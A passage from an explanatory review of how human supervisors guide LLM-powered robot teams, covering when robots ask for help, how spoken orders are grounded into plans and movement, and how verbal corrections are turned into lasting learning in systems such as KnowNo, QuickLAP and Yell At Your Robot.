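- The person must answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action.

The guarantee is also an average over situations and calibration sets, so it may not hold for every instruction. Ren and colleagues collected 400 examples and made the threshold stricter so that they could reuse the same set with 99% confidence in the guarantee. One robot's success rate also doesn't apply to a whole team. If five robots each had an 80% chance of acting correctly and their errors were independent, all five would be right only about 33% of the time.

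In a sorting task with a real robot arm and a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo succeeded in 74% of 50 trials. The robot asked for help on 58% of steps, compared with 72% under a simpler method that added up the LLM's raw confidences. Without help, the success rate was 38%. In a kitchen with a target of 85%, the robot's plans were correct 87% of the time, but it completed only 76% of tasks because of movement and vision failures, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

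These robots still asked for help often. In the sorting task, the arm asked at least once in 92% of trials. One person could answer one arm, but several robots asking this often would quickly fill a supervisor's time. Ren and colleagues designed KnowNo to keep the average number of options small, and left reducing the number of interruptions to later work.

### Robots that check each other's plans

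Robots can also settle some questions among themselves. *Conversational Language Models for Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Coordination* (Hunt, Godfrey and Soorati, 2024) demonstrates two rubbish-collecting robots whose LLM agents discussed a plan in text and then called the supervisor, who could also interrupt, to approve it. In the paper's example, one agent identified a missing connection between rooms in the other's route. Hunt and colleagues had to instruct the agents to negotiate because the LLM's normally polite responses avoided contradicting anyone. The paper reports no measured results.

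*HMCF*, the system with a group chat for the supervisor and robots, calls on the person less often. An assistant LLM agent divides a job among the robots, and each robot's own agent checks whether that robot can do its part. The robots regularly report their condition and progress. If one meets an obstacle or runs low on battery, the assistant collects every robot's location, battery level and progress and reassigns the work. If the assistant and a robot's agent disagree about the new plan, they tag the supervisor in the chat.

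The main test used 50 simulated household and workplace tasks, with 10 attempts at each. The supervisor was an expert who could answer each request only once, with "yes" or "no", and was always correct. The system succeeded in 76.6% of attempts without the robots' own checks or the supervisor, 88.2% with the checks alone, and 92.4% with both. The best rival system reached 88%. The checks added 11.6 percentage points and the supervisor added another 4.2, a relative gain that matches the headline improvement of 4.76%.

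In a laboratory demonstration, two wheeled robots and a robot dog searched for apples. When the smaller rover met an obstacle it couldn't pass, the assistant gave its task to the larger one. The robots found the apples but couldn't reach them, so they asked the supervisor for help. The demonstration shows that the whole system can work on real robots. However, it needs a reliable connection to a remote LLM, and its developers consider scaling it to dozens or hundreds of robots an unsolved problem.

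### How much should robots say?

A useful request includes the information the supervisor needs to answer it. With a generic alert such as "Robot 2 needs help", the supervisor has to work out the problem from a map and camera pictures. KnowNo's questions list the possible actions. Robots in the apple-finding system can send a photograph to an LLM agent, which describes the obstacle and suggests a solution. The LLM's explanation could save the supervisor time, but it will be misleading if the LLM misreads the photograph.

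Regular status reports help the supervisor keep track of robots that are not asking for anything. Jiang and colleagues note that too many requests can make people tire of alerts, while too few can leave them unaware of what the robots are doing.

*Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Shrutika and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a robot should talk in a simulated cooking game. Sixteen people each played 12 one-minute rounds with a single robot. The robot stayed silent, replied only when spoken to, made a suggestion about every 20 seconds, or gave constant instructions.

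In the easy kitchen, people scored highest with the robot that only replied, averaging 83.6 points. In the medium kitchen, they scored highest with the robot that gave constant instructions. In the hard kitchen, they scored higher with both talkative robots than with the quieter ones, and highest with the one that made occasional suggestions. Some players complained that the robot was less capable than they were, so they had to spend effort correcting it.

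People did not always prefer the robot that helped them most. In the easy kitchen, more than half preferred the silent robot, although it produced the lowest scores. But on average, people rated the robot as more trustworthy and intelligent the more it talked, even though more talk did not always improve the score. A supervisor could therefore trust a talkative robot more than its performance justifies.

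The game also stopped whenever a person and the robot discussed strategy. In a real search, the other robots would keep moving during the conversation, so the experiment probably underestimates the drawbacks of talking. The players also worked beside one robot instead of supervising a team.

### When a robot is confident and wrong

A robot that asks for help only when it is unsure won't ask when it is confident but wrong. If the LLM in the earlier example gave 0.92 to the wrong room, only that option would remain, and the robot would go there without asking. With ε = 0.2, the guarantee allows errors like this in up to a fifth of situations.

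Combining several answers helps only if their errors differ. Ren and colleagues asked the LLM the same question with 20 different sets of examples, and in some situations it never chose the correct answer. Copies of a robot's policy can likewise choose the same bad action, and the LLM agents in a team can all accept a bad plan, so that none of them tags the supervisor.

Conformal prediction limits how often such errors occur, as long as the new situations resemble the old ones. Sirius-Fleet's novelty detector is designed to catch unfamiliar situations, and its failure predictor can raise an alarm even when the robot's policy is confident. Rules based on movement also don't depend on the robot's confidence, so they can catch a robot that keeps driving confidently into a wall. But they would miss a robot that misunderstood its instructions and is steadily exploring the wrong tunnel, because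 it keeps moving and covering new ground. The supervisor could notice the mistake on the map, but only by checking on a robot that had not asked for help.

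## How does a sentence change what the robots do now?

Once the supervisor notices a problem, a correction has to reach the right robots and change their movement in time. Suppose three robots are searching a tunnel, and the supervisor sees cracks in the roof in a camera picture and says, "You two, leave the north corridor." Another person would probably understand at once, but software usually has to work through five steps, each of which can go wrong.

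### One order, step by step

The first step is speech recognition. A common mistake in Ameri and colleagues' test was transcribing "two" as "too". If that mistake turns "You two, leave the north corridor" into "You too, leave the north corridor", only one robot leaves, and the other stays under the cracked roof.

The software then has to decide which robots the supervisor means, or it may send a correct instruction to the wrong robot. An order for two robots could mean any of three pairs in a team of three, or any of ten in a team of five. If exactly two robots are in the north corridor, the order is enough to identify them. If three are there, the software needs other clues, such as which robots the supervisor has selected on the screen or has just been talking to.

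The next step is grounding, which means connecting words to particular things and places. The system in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* uses a map of objects, places where a robot can drive, and links between places joined by a clear path. An LLM receives this map as text and must match "the north corridor" to one or more places on it. The supervisor's description may not fit the map. In one test, the user asked about a black vehicle at the end of a driveway, but the map showed it at the beginning. The planner detected the mismatch and found the vehicle, but it could have searched the wrong end. "Leave" needs grounding too, because the software must choose a destination, and it might choose one that takes the robots under the cracks.

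A feasibility check compares the plan with what the robots can do. In the air-ground system, a validator rejects plans that misuse the robot's commands or are physically impossible, and gives the LLM the reason so it can try again. But the validator relies on the map. When the researchers checked 106 links that a drone had mapped from the air, 11 were wrong. A plan that uses a wrong link can pass the check and then fail on the ground.

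During execution, a controller on each robot turns the plan into movement. The robot may meet an obstacle, lose track of its position or lose contact. In one field test, a robot lost track of where it was because a gust blew leaves around its laser scanner. Another mission failed because the robot lost the connection to its LLM. Even if both robots leave the corridor, the planner may send them back later if the system hasn't recorded the order.

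Small error rates add up over five steps. If each step were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, the whole order would be right only about 77% of the time.

### Four ways to get from words to movement

Designers can merge some of these steps or do part of the work before the mission. Their choice affects how fast the robots react, what the supervisor can ask for, and whether anyone can check the result before the robots move.

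| Route | Speed | What the supervisor can ask for | What someone can check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy takes in the sentence directly | Several decisions a second | Skills similar to those in the training recordings | No plan to check |
| An LLM turns the sentence into numbers, which steer a fast policy | Milliseconds per decision, once the LLM has processed the sentence | Destinations | Numbers that people cannot read |
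| A small network follows subtasks prepared in advance | Milliseconds per decision | Types of mission prepared in advance | The order of the subtasks |
| An LLM writes and revises a plan | Limited by the LLM and the connection to it | The widest range of requests | The written plan |

### Putting the words straight into the policy

Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm to push plastic blocks around a board in *Interactive Language*. Their policy, π(a | s, l), chooses an arm movement a based on recent camera images s and the current sentence l. It does this five times a second, so a new sentence can change the movement almost immediately.

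To collect training data, ten operators controlled four arms for about 2,700 robot-hours, arranging the blocks into lines and shapes. Then 64 people watched recordings, marked where each action began and ended, and wrote a matching command, such as "nudge the yellow heart a bit right". This produced 299,000 short demonstrations with 87,000 different commands. Training adjusted the policy to minimise the squared difference between its movements and the operators'. Labelling took more effort than controlling the arms, and the labelled actions covered only 18% of the recorded time.

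In 200 trials of 20 randomly chosen commands, the policy succeeded about 93.5% of the time. Lynch and colleagues then set 20 longer goals, such as sorting the blocks by colour, and tried each three times. When a person could give new instructions at any time, 85% of attempts succeeded. Only 25% succeeded in the open-loop version, where the person had to choose all the instructions and their order before the arm moved.

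The gap is much larger than the margins of error, which were 16 and 19 percentage points. But live corrections might matter less for a wheeled robot that can steer around obstacles. A block pushed at a single point slides and turns unpredictably, so a fixed list of instructions soon becomes useless. Live corrections also took more of the person's attention, averaging 15 instructions per attempt instead of 6.5.

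One person also guided four arms at once by speech. Each arm could carry out a short instruction by itself, which gave the person time to talk to the others. Lynch and colleagues present this as a demonstration and report no success rate, so it doesn't show how much performance suffers when one person divides their attention. The arms were all doing the same task rather than dividing up a job as a team.

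The main weakness of this approach is that it produces no plan for a person or a validator to check. The supervisor finds out that the policy has misunderstood only when the arm moves the wrong way, which is a bigger problem in a damaged tunnel than with plastic blocks. The instructions also don't change the policy itself, whereas a later system, Yell At Your Robot, learns from spoken corrections.

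### Turning each sentence into numbers

A large LLM is usually too slow to choose every movement of a robot that has to react to its teammates. *Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation* (Morad, Blumenkamp and colleagues, 2024) uses an LLM only once for each order, to turn the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. "Navigate to the left edge" and "The west edge is your target" should produce similar numbers. A small policy combines each robot's embedding with the positions and velocities of the team and chooses a direction in less than two milliseconds.

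The choice of LLM affects how accurately the numbers in an embedding represent a place. Morad and colleagues trained a network to recover the intended position from an embedding, then tested it on new sentences. The average error was 7 centimetres with the LLM they chose but nearly a metre with another, an error nobody could spot by reading the numbers.

The method needs little time on real robots. One robot moved randomly for 90 minutes, and software combined moments from the recording to imitate a team. The policy then learned through offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recordings instead of having the robots try new actions. It earned reward for moving closer to the goal and lost reward for collisions. In simulation, 22 minutes of recordings worked nearly as well as the full set.

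Morad and colleagues then gave five real robots new orders every 30 seconds. In 18 of 20 rounds with sentences that were not in the training data, the robots' average distance from their goals fell below 25 centimetres. A round could count as a success even if one robot was far from its goal. For example, if four robots were 5 centimetres from their goals and one was a metre away, the average would be 24 centimetres. The robots also learned to give way when they blocked each other, so the supervisor didn't have to direct them around one another.

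But these robots can only navigate, and each one needs its own sentence. Before the fast policy could act on "You two, leave the north corridor", other software would have to work out which robots are meant, choose a safe way out, and give each robot an order with its own destination.

### Preparing the order of subtasks

Some missions have to happen in a certain order. Sebastián, Pfitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language*, represent a mission as an automaton, which is a set of subtasks with rules for moving between them. For the order "Find the purple flag, take it to the switch, then go to the goal", the rules might be:

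| Current subtask | Event | Next subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flag | Flag found | Take it to the switch |
| Take it to the switch | Flag lost | Find the flag |
| Take it to the switch | Switch reached | Go to the goal |

The next subtask is hₖ₊₁ = δ(hₖ, pₖ), where hₖ is the current subtask, pₖ is the latest event, and δ is the set of rules. Irrelevant events leave the subtask unchanged.

Before the mission, a language model breaks example missions into subtasks and events. A small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier events, learns to follow these examples. A second network learns how to carry out each subtask through multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each robot runs its own copy of the networks, makes each decision in less than a millisecond, and doesn't need to contact a language model.

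Sebastián and colleagues ran the system eight times on real robots. Six runs included disruptions, such as a lost flag or a person pushing robots out of position, and the robots recovered. In one run, the flag was "lost" while the robots were on their way to the switch. They turned back, found the flag again about three seconds later, and finished the mission.

The researchers also compared the system with an LLM planner in a simulated rescue. Two scouts had to find casualties, and two carriers had to lift each casualty together. The small network succeeded every time with a limit of 800 steps, and in 30% to 65% of attempts with a limit of 250, depending on the rescue order. The LLM planner never succeeded. It gave the scouts sensible instructions but could not keep the carriers synchronised. The planner was Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, and the researchers called it only once every 20 steps,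 so the result is better evidence of how hard close coordination is with a slow planner than of the limits of current LLMs.

A person can inspect the subtasks and rules before the mission and test whether the network follows them. In Sebastián and colleagues' tests, which used 500 event sequences for each task, the network always chose the correct next subtask. But a confusing order can start a robot on the wrong subtask. One order that caused trouble referred to "the second release plate in the room after the left-most bay". A supervisor under pressure might easily give an order that is just as hard to follow.

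This approach also limits what the supervisor can ask for. The command "Leave the north corridor" would work only if training had prepared the robots to abandon an area, and a new type of mission may need new examples and more training. The tests covered disruptions from lost flags, missed events and displaced robots, but not a supervisor changing the mission partway through.

### Planning during the mission

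An LLM that plans during the mission can handle requests that nobody prepared for. The air-ground system uses GPT-4o to plan for a wheeled robot. In one test, a user said they had heard that a bridge was blocked and asked the robot to check. The planner listed objects to look for, including cars, cones and debris, then told the robot to drive to a nearby road and map the bridge. The robot found a person, a car and a construction cone, and reported that the bridge was probably blocked.

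The planner writes a short sequence of actions, then plans again using updates to the map and any new request from the supervisor. In two demonstrations at an office park, a drone mapped the area from above while the wheeled robot explored it. The missions lasted 35 and 40 minutes, and the supervisor interacted with the robot 21 and 19 times, or once every 100 to 126 seconds, often giving it a new task in response to what it had found. If five robots each needed the same amount of direction, the supervisor would have to interact with one of them every 20 to 25 seconds.

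The robot drove itself for 90% of the first mission and 93% of the second. A safety operator took over mainly because of moving vehicles or because of small hazards the robot could not detect, such as potholes and kerbs. So a robot can understand the request and make a reasonable plan but still need help carrying it out.

The system can correct some of its map errors. If the controller cannot follow a supposedly clear path within a time limit, the software removes that path from the map and the planner looks for another. It removed 8 paths in one mission and 15 in the other. This makes the plan more reliable over time, but the robot may have to get stuck before the software detects the error.

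Of the four routes, this one gives the supervisor the most freedom and produces a plan people can read, but it is slow and needs a connection to a remote LLM. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* can also run several ground robots but does not coordinate them, so if two had to leave a narrow corridor, the supervisor might have to decide which should go first.

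### Do robot teams change course when told?

*Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (Ravanbakhsh and Moradi, 2026) combines an LLM with policies at two levels. The LLM extracts priorities, hazards and goals from an instruction. A high-level policy uses this information to choose a strategy, such as searching for victims or avoiding a hazard, and low-level policies control the robots' movements. The robots share a record of their observations and the supervisor's instructions, so a hazard that a drone detects can change a ground robot's route.

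One study simulated two drones and two ground robots in a two-dimensional disaster area. After a new instruction, the language-grounded team changed its strategy within a few steps in about 70–72% of the tested interventions, compared with about 50% for a similar system without language grounding. When the language-grounded team adapted, it usually needed one or two decision steps.

These figures are weak evidence about human supervision. Ravanbakhsh and Moradi write that "human operators" gave instructions during the simulations, but they report no participants. They also do not report how many interventions they tested, who or what generated them, or how they chose the timing. It is therefore unclear whether anyone supervised the robots live or the instructions came from a script.

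The 50% figure is also hard to interpret. If the comparison team had no access to the instructions, its apparent responses must have been changes of strategy that it would have made anyway. The language-grounded team may have made some of the same changes without the instructions, so the instructions may have changed its strategy in far fewer than 70% of cases.

The hazard results are more directly relevant to the cracked roof. With language grounding, the robots avoided marked hazard zones in just over 70% of simulated missions, compared with about 55% without it. Ravanbakhsh and Moradi describe the system's adaptation to human input as "immediate", but that is true at best of the cases in which it adapted, since even with language grounding the robots entered a hazard zone in more than a quarter of missions.

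### How well do LLMs understand interruptions?

A correction can be harder to interpret than a new command because its meaning depends on what the robot is already doing. In *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026) collected 484 typed instructions for a virtual household robot, written by four of the researchers. Of these, 39 interrupted a plan that was going well and 38 came after an action had failed partway through a plan. The software paused after each action so that the researchers could interrupt, which is much easier than correcting a robot that keeps moving.

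An LLM had to turn each instruction into a list of actions involving the right objects. In one exchange, the robot was already holding an egg when the person typed "actually take it to the pot". The LLM correctly matched "it" to the egg, but the new plan began by picking the egg up again.

Stoyanchev and colleagues used the collected instructions to test two models, GPT-5 mini and a small open model called Qwen3-4B. With five similar examples to guide them, the models produced exactly the right list for 67% and 59% of the instructions. With ten examples, the scores varied by type of instruction:

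| Type of instruction | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| New command after a successful plan | 74% | 71% |
| Interruption of a plan that was going well | 50% | 50% |
| Correction after a failed action partway through | 42% | 30% |

The scoring was strict, so a different plan that would also have worked could count as wrong. The last two groups were small, so a single instruction changed a score by about 2.6 percentage points. The researchers avoided very large models because they considered them impractical to use for every utterance. A larger model might interpret more corrections correctly, but the supervisor might have to wait longer for a response.

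Part of the difficulty was deciding what to do with the rest of the old plan. If a robot is making coffee and someone tells it to wash a dirty cup first, it has to go back to making coffee afterward. Stoyanchev and colleagues let the LLM write "continue" in place of the remaining actions, which ordinary software then filled in. Without this shortcut, the scores for interruptions fell from 50% to 24% for GPT-5 mini and 21% for Qwen3-4B.

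A robot team could use a similar method, with the LLM specifying only the change and ordinary software keeping the rest of the plan. In a three-robot team, "You two, leave the north corridor" would give two robots a route out and remove the corridor from their search, without changing the third robot's task.

The system could ask the supervisor to confirm the plan before the robots act, as Ameri and colleagues' design does for critical commands. This would catch some mistakes but not all. While collecting the household instructions, the researchers saw each plan before the robot carried it out and corrected about 20% of the plans. When they checked the data later, they found they had sometimes approved a wrong interpretation of an interruption. These experts were typing instructions to one virtual robot that waited for their answer, whereas a supervisor would have to check the plan while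 several real robots kept moving.

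## How does a sentence change what one robot learns?

A robot learns from a correction only if the system turns it into something that lasts. The correction can become an example in the training data, a change to the reward function, a score for a particular action, or a note that the system looks up later. Researchers have tried all four, each time with one robot.

### Storing the sentence as an example

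*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-armed robot controlled by a two-level policy. The high-level policy uses camera images from the last few seconds to pick a short instruction, such as "pick up the sponge". The low-level policy turns the instruction into arm movements. Both learned by imitation from recordings of operators saying what they were about to do and then doing it by remote control.

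Because the instruction between the two levels is in ordinary words, a person can replace it by speaking. In simplified form, the rule is:

π_deploy(a | o) = π_L(a | o, l_user) if the person intervenes

π_deploy(a | o) = π_L(a | o, l_H) otherwise

Here π_L is the low-level policy, o is what the robot observes, and a is the movement it makes. l_user is the person's sentence, and l_H is the instruction the high-level policy chose.

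The correction becomes feedback when the software saves it with what the robot's cameras showed at the time, including the two seconds before the person spoke, to allow for reaction time. Training then updates the high-level policy on both the old recordings and the new remarks, so that it tends to choose the person's instruction in similar situations. The low-level policy stays the same, so the robot gets better at choosing when to use its skills but doesn't gain new ones.

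Shi and colleagues tested the robot on packing three objects into a small plastic bag, scooping ingredients into a bag to make trail mix, and scrubbing 12 gummy sweets off a plate. They ran 20 trials for each evaluation.

| Task | Success before feedback | Gain while a person corrected the robot | Gain after training, with nobody helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing one, two and three objects | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25 to 50 points | 20 to 45 points |
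| Adding one, two and three ingredients | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30 to 45 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Preparing the plate and sponge; removing sweets | 85%; 60% | 15 to 25 points | 15 to 25 points |

The gains are given as ranges because they vary across the stages of each task. Before the feedback, the robot never packed all three objects, and afterwards it did so in somewhere between 20% and 45% of trials. With only 20 trials, a gain of 15 percentage points means three more successes, so the smallest gains could be partly luck.

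For the packing task, the spoken corrections added only 2,028 short segments to the 41,517 in the original recordings, or about 5%. The people who gave them had no background in computer science or robotics research. Before this training, the high-level policy rarely chose a corrective instruction. Afterwards, it output instructions for the low-level policy to open the gripper wider before a second attempt, or to "wiggle" an object that had caught on the bag.

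So few remarks were enough because the low-level policy could already carry them out. The researchers had watched earlier versions of the robot fail, noted what they wished they could tell it, and recorded operators performing those corrections by remote control. The paper's claim that the robot improves without extra remote control applies only to the later stage. Even with a person correcting it live, the robot was far from perfect, and Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress requires a better low-level policy. Similarly, a search robot can't follow an instruction to squeeze past a barrel if it has never learned to squeeze past obstacles.

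### Rewriting the seconds before a stop

OLAF, an earlier system, changes the recorded movements themselves. In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a person watched a robot arm, pressed a stop button when it went wrong, and typed what it should have done. People take about one or two seconds to notice a mistake and react, so the bad movements are probably at the end of the recording, and OLAF uses an LLM to replace them.

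The LLM receives the positions of the gripper and the objects as numbers, along with the person's remark and a list of small movements to choose from. In an example from the paper, the gripper is at (21, 3, 90), a metal nut is at (−11, 13, 83), and the person has typed "You should aim at the nut to grasp it." The largest gap is 32 units along the first axis, so a sensible choice would be to move 20 units toward the nut along that axis. The software adds the chosen movement to each of the robot's actions just before the stop. Training on the altered recording and the original data then teaches the policy to move that way in similar situations.

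OLAF improved the success rate by 20.0% on average across four simulated tasks and two real ones. When people gave only verbal corrections, without physically correcting the robot, the average improvement was 17.8%.

Unlike the policy in *Yell At Your Robot*, OLAF's policy doesn't have to understand language. But OLAF needs accurate positions for the relevant objects, which are easy to get for a nut on a table and much harder to get for rubble in a tunnel. *Yell At Your Robot* works directly from camera images.

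The two projects also treat mistakes differently. When an operator made a mistake while recording the original data for *Yell At Your Robot*, a foot pedal marked the correction and the researchers deleted the segment leading up to it. Otherwise, the robot might have learned to make the mistake and then fix it. OLAF keeps the faulty segment and repairs it, which trains the policy directly to avoid the mistake, provided the LLM chose the right repair.

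### Changing what the robot is rewarded for

A training example shows the robot what to do in one situation, while a change to the reward function affects every plan it makes afterwards. Researchers were inferring rewards from free-form speech before today's LLMs. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) used software to judge whether a remark was positive or negative about each feature of a task, then estimated the speaker's reward function from those judgements.

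*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published at Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) combines a person's remark with a physical correction, such as a turn of the steering wheel. The correction shows exactly where the person wants the robot to go but not why. The person may give the reason in the remark but rarely specifies how far the robot should move.

In QuickLAP, the robot scores each possible path with a weighted sum:

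R = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Each Φ measures one feature of the path, such as its distance from obstacles, and the matching weight θ sets how much that feature matters. The robot follows the path with the highest score. When a person pushes the robot onto another path, each feature changes by an amount ΔΦ. An older method uses only this change and raises the weight of every feature that the push increased. This is a problem because one push usually changes several features at once.

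QuickLAP uses two LLM calls to interpret the remark. One marks the features that the remark is about. The other estimates how far each weight should move, μ, and how confident it is. For each feature, the software then finds the change in weight, d, that makes this expression as large as possible:

dΔΦ − Λd²/2 − (μ − d)²/(2σ²)

The first part favours a change that agrees with the push. The second makes it costly to move far from the current weight, and Λ is large for features that the remark was not about, so their weights hardly move. The third makes it costly to disagree with the LLM's estimate, and σ² is small when the LLM is confident. The maximum is where the slope is zero:

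ΔΦ − Λd + (μ − d)/σ² = 0

Solving for d gives the update:

d = (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Suppose a search robot is driving along the left wall of a tunnel towards a barrel, and the supervisor steers it towards the middle. The new path is one unit further from both the barrel and the wall, so ΔΦ = 1 for each feature. If Λ = 1 and the supervisor makes no remark, both weights rise by 1. The robot will now avoid walls as well as barrels, even though the doorways are in the walls.

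If the supervisor also says "Keep away from the barrels", the LLM might mark only the barrel feature and output a large change with high confidence (μ = 2, σ² = 0.25). The barrel weight rises by (0.25 × 1 + 2) / (1 × 0.25 + 1) = 1.8. The wall feature is unmarked, so Λ might be 100, with μ = 0 and σ² = 4, and its weight rises by only 4 / 401, or about 0.01. For a vague remark such as "Careful!", the LLM might mark both features with low confidence, giving Λ = 1, μ = 0.5 and σ² = 4 for each.

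| What the supervisor does | Change in barrel weight | Change in wall weight |
|---|---|---|
| Steers without speaking | 1 | 1 |
| Steers and says "Careful!" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Steers and says "Keep away from the barrels" | 1.8 | 0.01 |

The clear remark settles which feature the supervisor meant. The vague one leaves the result close to what steering alone would have produced.

### How well QuickLAP works

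Abi Nader and colleagues first tested QuickLAP with simulated people whose true weights they knew. In a driving scene with a traffic cone and a puddle, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned weights by 87%, from 0.594 with physical corrections alone to 0.076. In a robot-arm task, it reduced the error by about 56%, from 0.102 to 0.044, less than the "over 70%" reduction stated in the paper's abstract.

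In these simulations, a version that used only the words in its update did about as well as the full system, but its LLM still received a description of what the physical correction had changed. Performance dropped when the researchers removed that description. This is a problem for a supervisor who only speaks, because there is no physical correction to help the LLM interpret the remark.

The difference between QuickLAP and its words-only version was clearer when real people did the teaching. Fifteen non-experts watched a driving behaviour, then taught it to a simulated car using a steering wheel and speech. QuickLAP learned the behaviour with significantly less error than the words-only version or physical corrections alone, and participants preferred it to both. They also found it more understandable and collaborative than physical corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use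 or more predictable.

Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the result to how people talk. The simulated remarks referred directly to features, while real participants said things like "move to the right lane", which matched no feature. The robot then had to learn more from the physical correction. A robot also can't learn about a feature its designers left out. If a search robot has no measure of how solid the floor is, there is no weight for "Stay off the soft ground" to change.

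In an earlier pilot with 12 expert users and a real robot arm, recording and interpreting each remark took roughly three to six seconds. That is quick for learning, and nothing urgent has to wait for it because the person has already moved the robot by hand.

Words can also be linked to a reward without physical corrections. In *From Words to Rewards*, Urcelay and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to label individual situations based on written feedback, then trained a reward model on the labels. They report that, in tests with human participants, this needed fewer interactions than the methods they compared it with.

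### Sorting what the person says

When people teach, they usually mix kinds of feedback, and might criticise the last move, name a better one and suggest the next all at once. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo, 2024) introduced ECLAIR, which uses an LLM to separate these parts. If a robot goes left and the person says "That's wrong! You should have gone right. Now try to go up!", the LLM produces an evaluation of −1, a correction of "right" and guidance of "up".

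Each part has a different effect. The robot keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate how good action a is in situation s. The evaluation, h, moves the value of the action that the robot took:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α(h − Q(s, a))

The learning rate, α, controls the size of the change. The correction moves the value of the better action towards 1 in the same way:

Q′(s, a_c) = Q(s, a_c) + α(1 − Q(s, a_c))

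If both values start at zero and α is 0.5, "left" drops to −0.5 and "right" rises to 0.5. Guidance makes the robot go up next without changing the table. So, in the terms used here, the evaluation and the "correction" are both feedback, while the guidance is a command for one step.

Tarakli and colleagues recruited 12 people to teach a small wheeled robot to pick up a cube and put it down elsewhere on a 25-square grid. Each person taught it for eight rounds with ECLAIR and eight with TAMER, an older method that learns only from approval and disapproval. With TAMER, people gave feedback by pressing buttons marked "correct" and "wrong". ECLAIR was over 70% more effective across the teaching rounds.

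That figure reflects obedience as well as learning, because a person using ECLAIR could tell the robot where to go at every step, so it could succeed in the first round just by following instructions. Better evidence of learning is that people gave ECLAIR less advice as the rounds went on, while they gave TAMER about the same amount throughout. The task also had only 50 possible situations. With a table like this, what the robot learns about one square doesn't apply to the next, so a robot in a real tunnel would need a policy that generalises.

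### Keeping the lesson as text

DROC stores what it has learned from past corrections and retrieves the relevant parts when a similar situation comes up, without changing the robot's trained networks. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, describes this approach as distilling corrections into knowledge that an LLM agent can use later, which means keeping the general point instead of the exact words. If a person says "Stop, not through there, the floor's going", a system might store "The boiler room floor is weak".

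A stored note can affect the next plan, and anyone can read it or delete it, but it is hard to decide when the note applies. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a robot that is told "Move to the left" because its goal is on the left. If the goal is on the right next time, following the stored words will move the robot away from it. OLAF avoids this by training the policy to connect the movement with what the cameras showed. A note that included the reason for the instruction would be less likely to mislead, but the LLM would have to work out that reason correctly.

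Liu and colleagues also object that an LLM takes one to five seconds per decision. This delay matters little if the LLM only reads its notes and makes the plan, while a faster controller handles the movements.

### Which kind of lesson suits which remark?

These systems perform tasks that have almost nothing in common, so their success rates can't be used to rank them. Their practical differences are easier to compare.

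| What the remark changes | Data needed | When later behaviour changes | Where the lesson applies | Checking and undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of instructions (*Yell At Your Robot*) | Hundreds or thousands of corrected segments, and a policy that can already obey them | After retraining | Situations that look similar | Sentences are readable; undoing them means retraining or going back to an older policy |
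| Recorded movements (OLAF) | A set of stopped attempts with remarks, and object positions | After retraining | Situations that look similar | New movements are lists of numbers; undoing them means retraining or going back |
| Reward weights (QuickLAP) | One push and one remark, with features chosen in advance | At the next plan, seconds later | Anywhere with the same features | A few named weights, easy to restore |
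| Values of actions (ECLAIR) | Remarks about single actions | Next time the robot is in the same situation | That situation only | Readable in a small table |
| Stored text (DROC) | As little as one correction | Next time the system retrieves it | Wherever the system judges it relevant | Readable and easy to delete |

"The boiler room floor is weak" is a fact about one building, so a note suits it better than retraining. "Keep further from barrels" is a preference that a reward weight can express. It is hard to write down how far to tilt a scoop without spilling the nuts, so retraining is worth the wait for lessons like that. A system could also use a remark as a note straight away, then train on it once someone has checked that it's right.

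### Coaching large models by voice

The policies in *Yell At Your Robot* and OLAF were small networks that had learned a few tasks. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a sentence into movements. VLAs are trained on data from many tasks and often from many kinds of robot.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about five billion parameters from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It learned from recordings with detailed descriptions of each step, so a person can talk it through a task it hasn't done before. When the company asked the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better with spoken instructions for each step. After several coached attempts, the team used the instructions to train a high-level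 policy that could produce the steps without a person.

This is the *Yell At Your Robot* method with a far more capable low-level policy. The new high-level policy also uses the overall task and the instructions so far, while the old one used only a few recent images. Several people worked on both methods, including Lucy Xiaoyang Shi, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn.

The 2024 success rates are therefore out of date, because they describe a robot that needed between 265 and 1,170 recordings for each task before anyone could usefully correct it. The same applies to the finding that GPT-4V, then a leading model, was a poor high-level policy because it often misjudged where things were. But the method of learning from stored instructions is still used, and the older study remains useful because it compared the same tasks before, during and after feedback. The air-fryer example applies coaching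 to a new task, but one example from the developer can't show how often coaching works.

Some robots respond to remarks without learning from them. In Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot, a high-level model responds to "that's not trash" by changing its next instruction to the low-level policy, which by itself only corrects the robot's behavior. "Coaching" also doesn't always mean speech. Physical Intelligence uses the word for part of Recap, a method that has trained robots to make espresso and fold laundry, and *ESI* (2026) describes the corrections in Recap as expert interventions.

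*ESI* removes the person from most of the teaching. A larger model that can interpret images and text decides what the robot should do and corrects it, and training then updates the VLA using the interventions that worked. This could provide far more feedback than a supervisor has time to give, but any mistake the larger model repeats could also become part of the robot's training.

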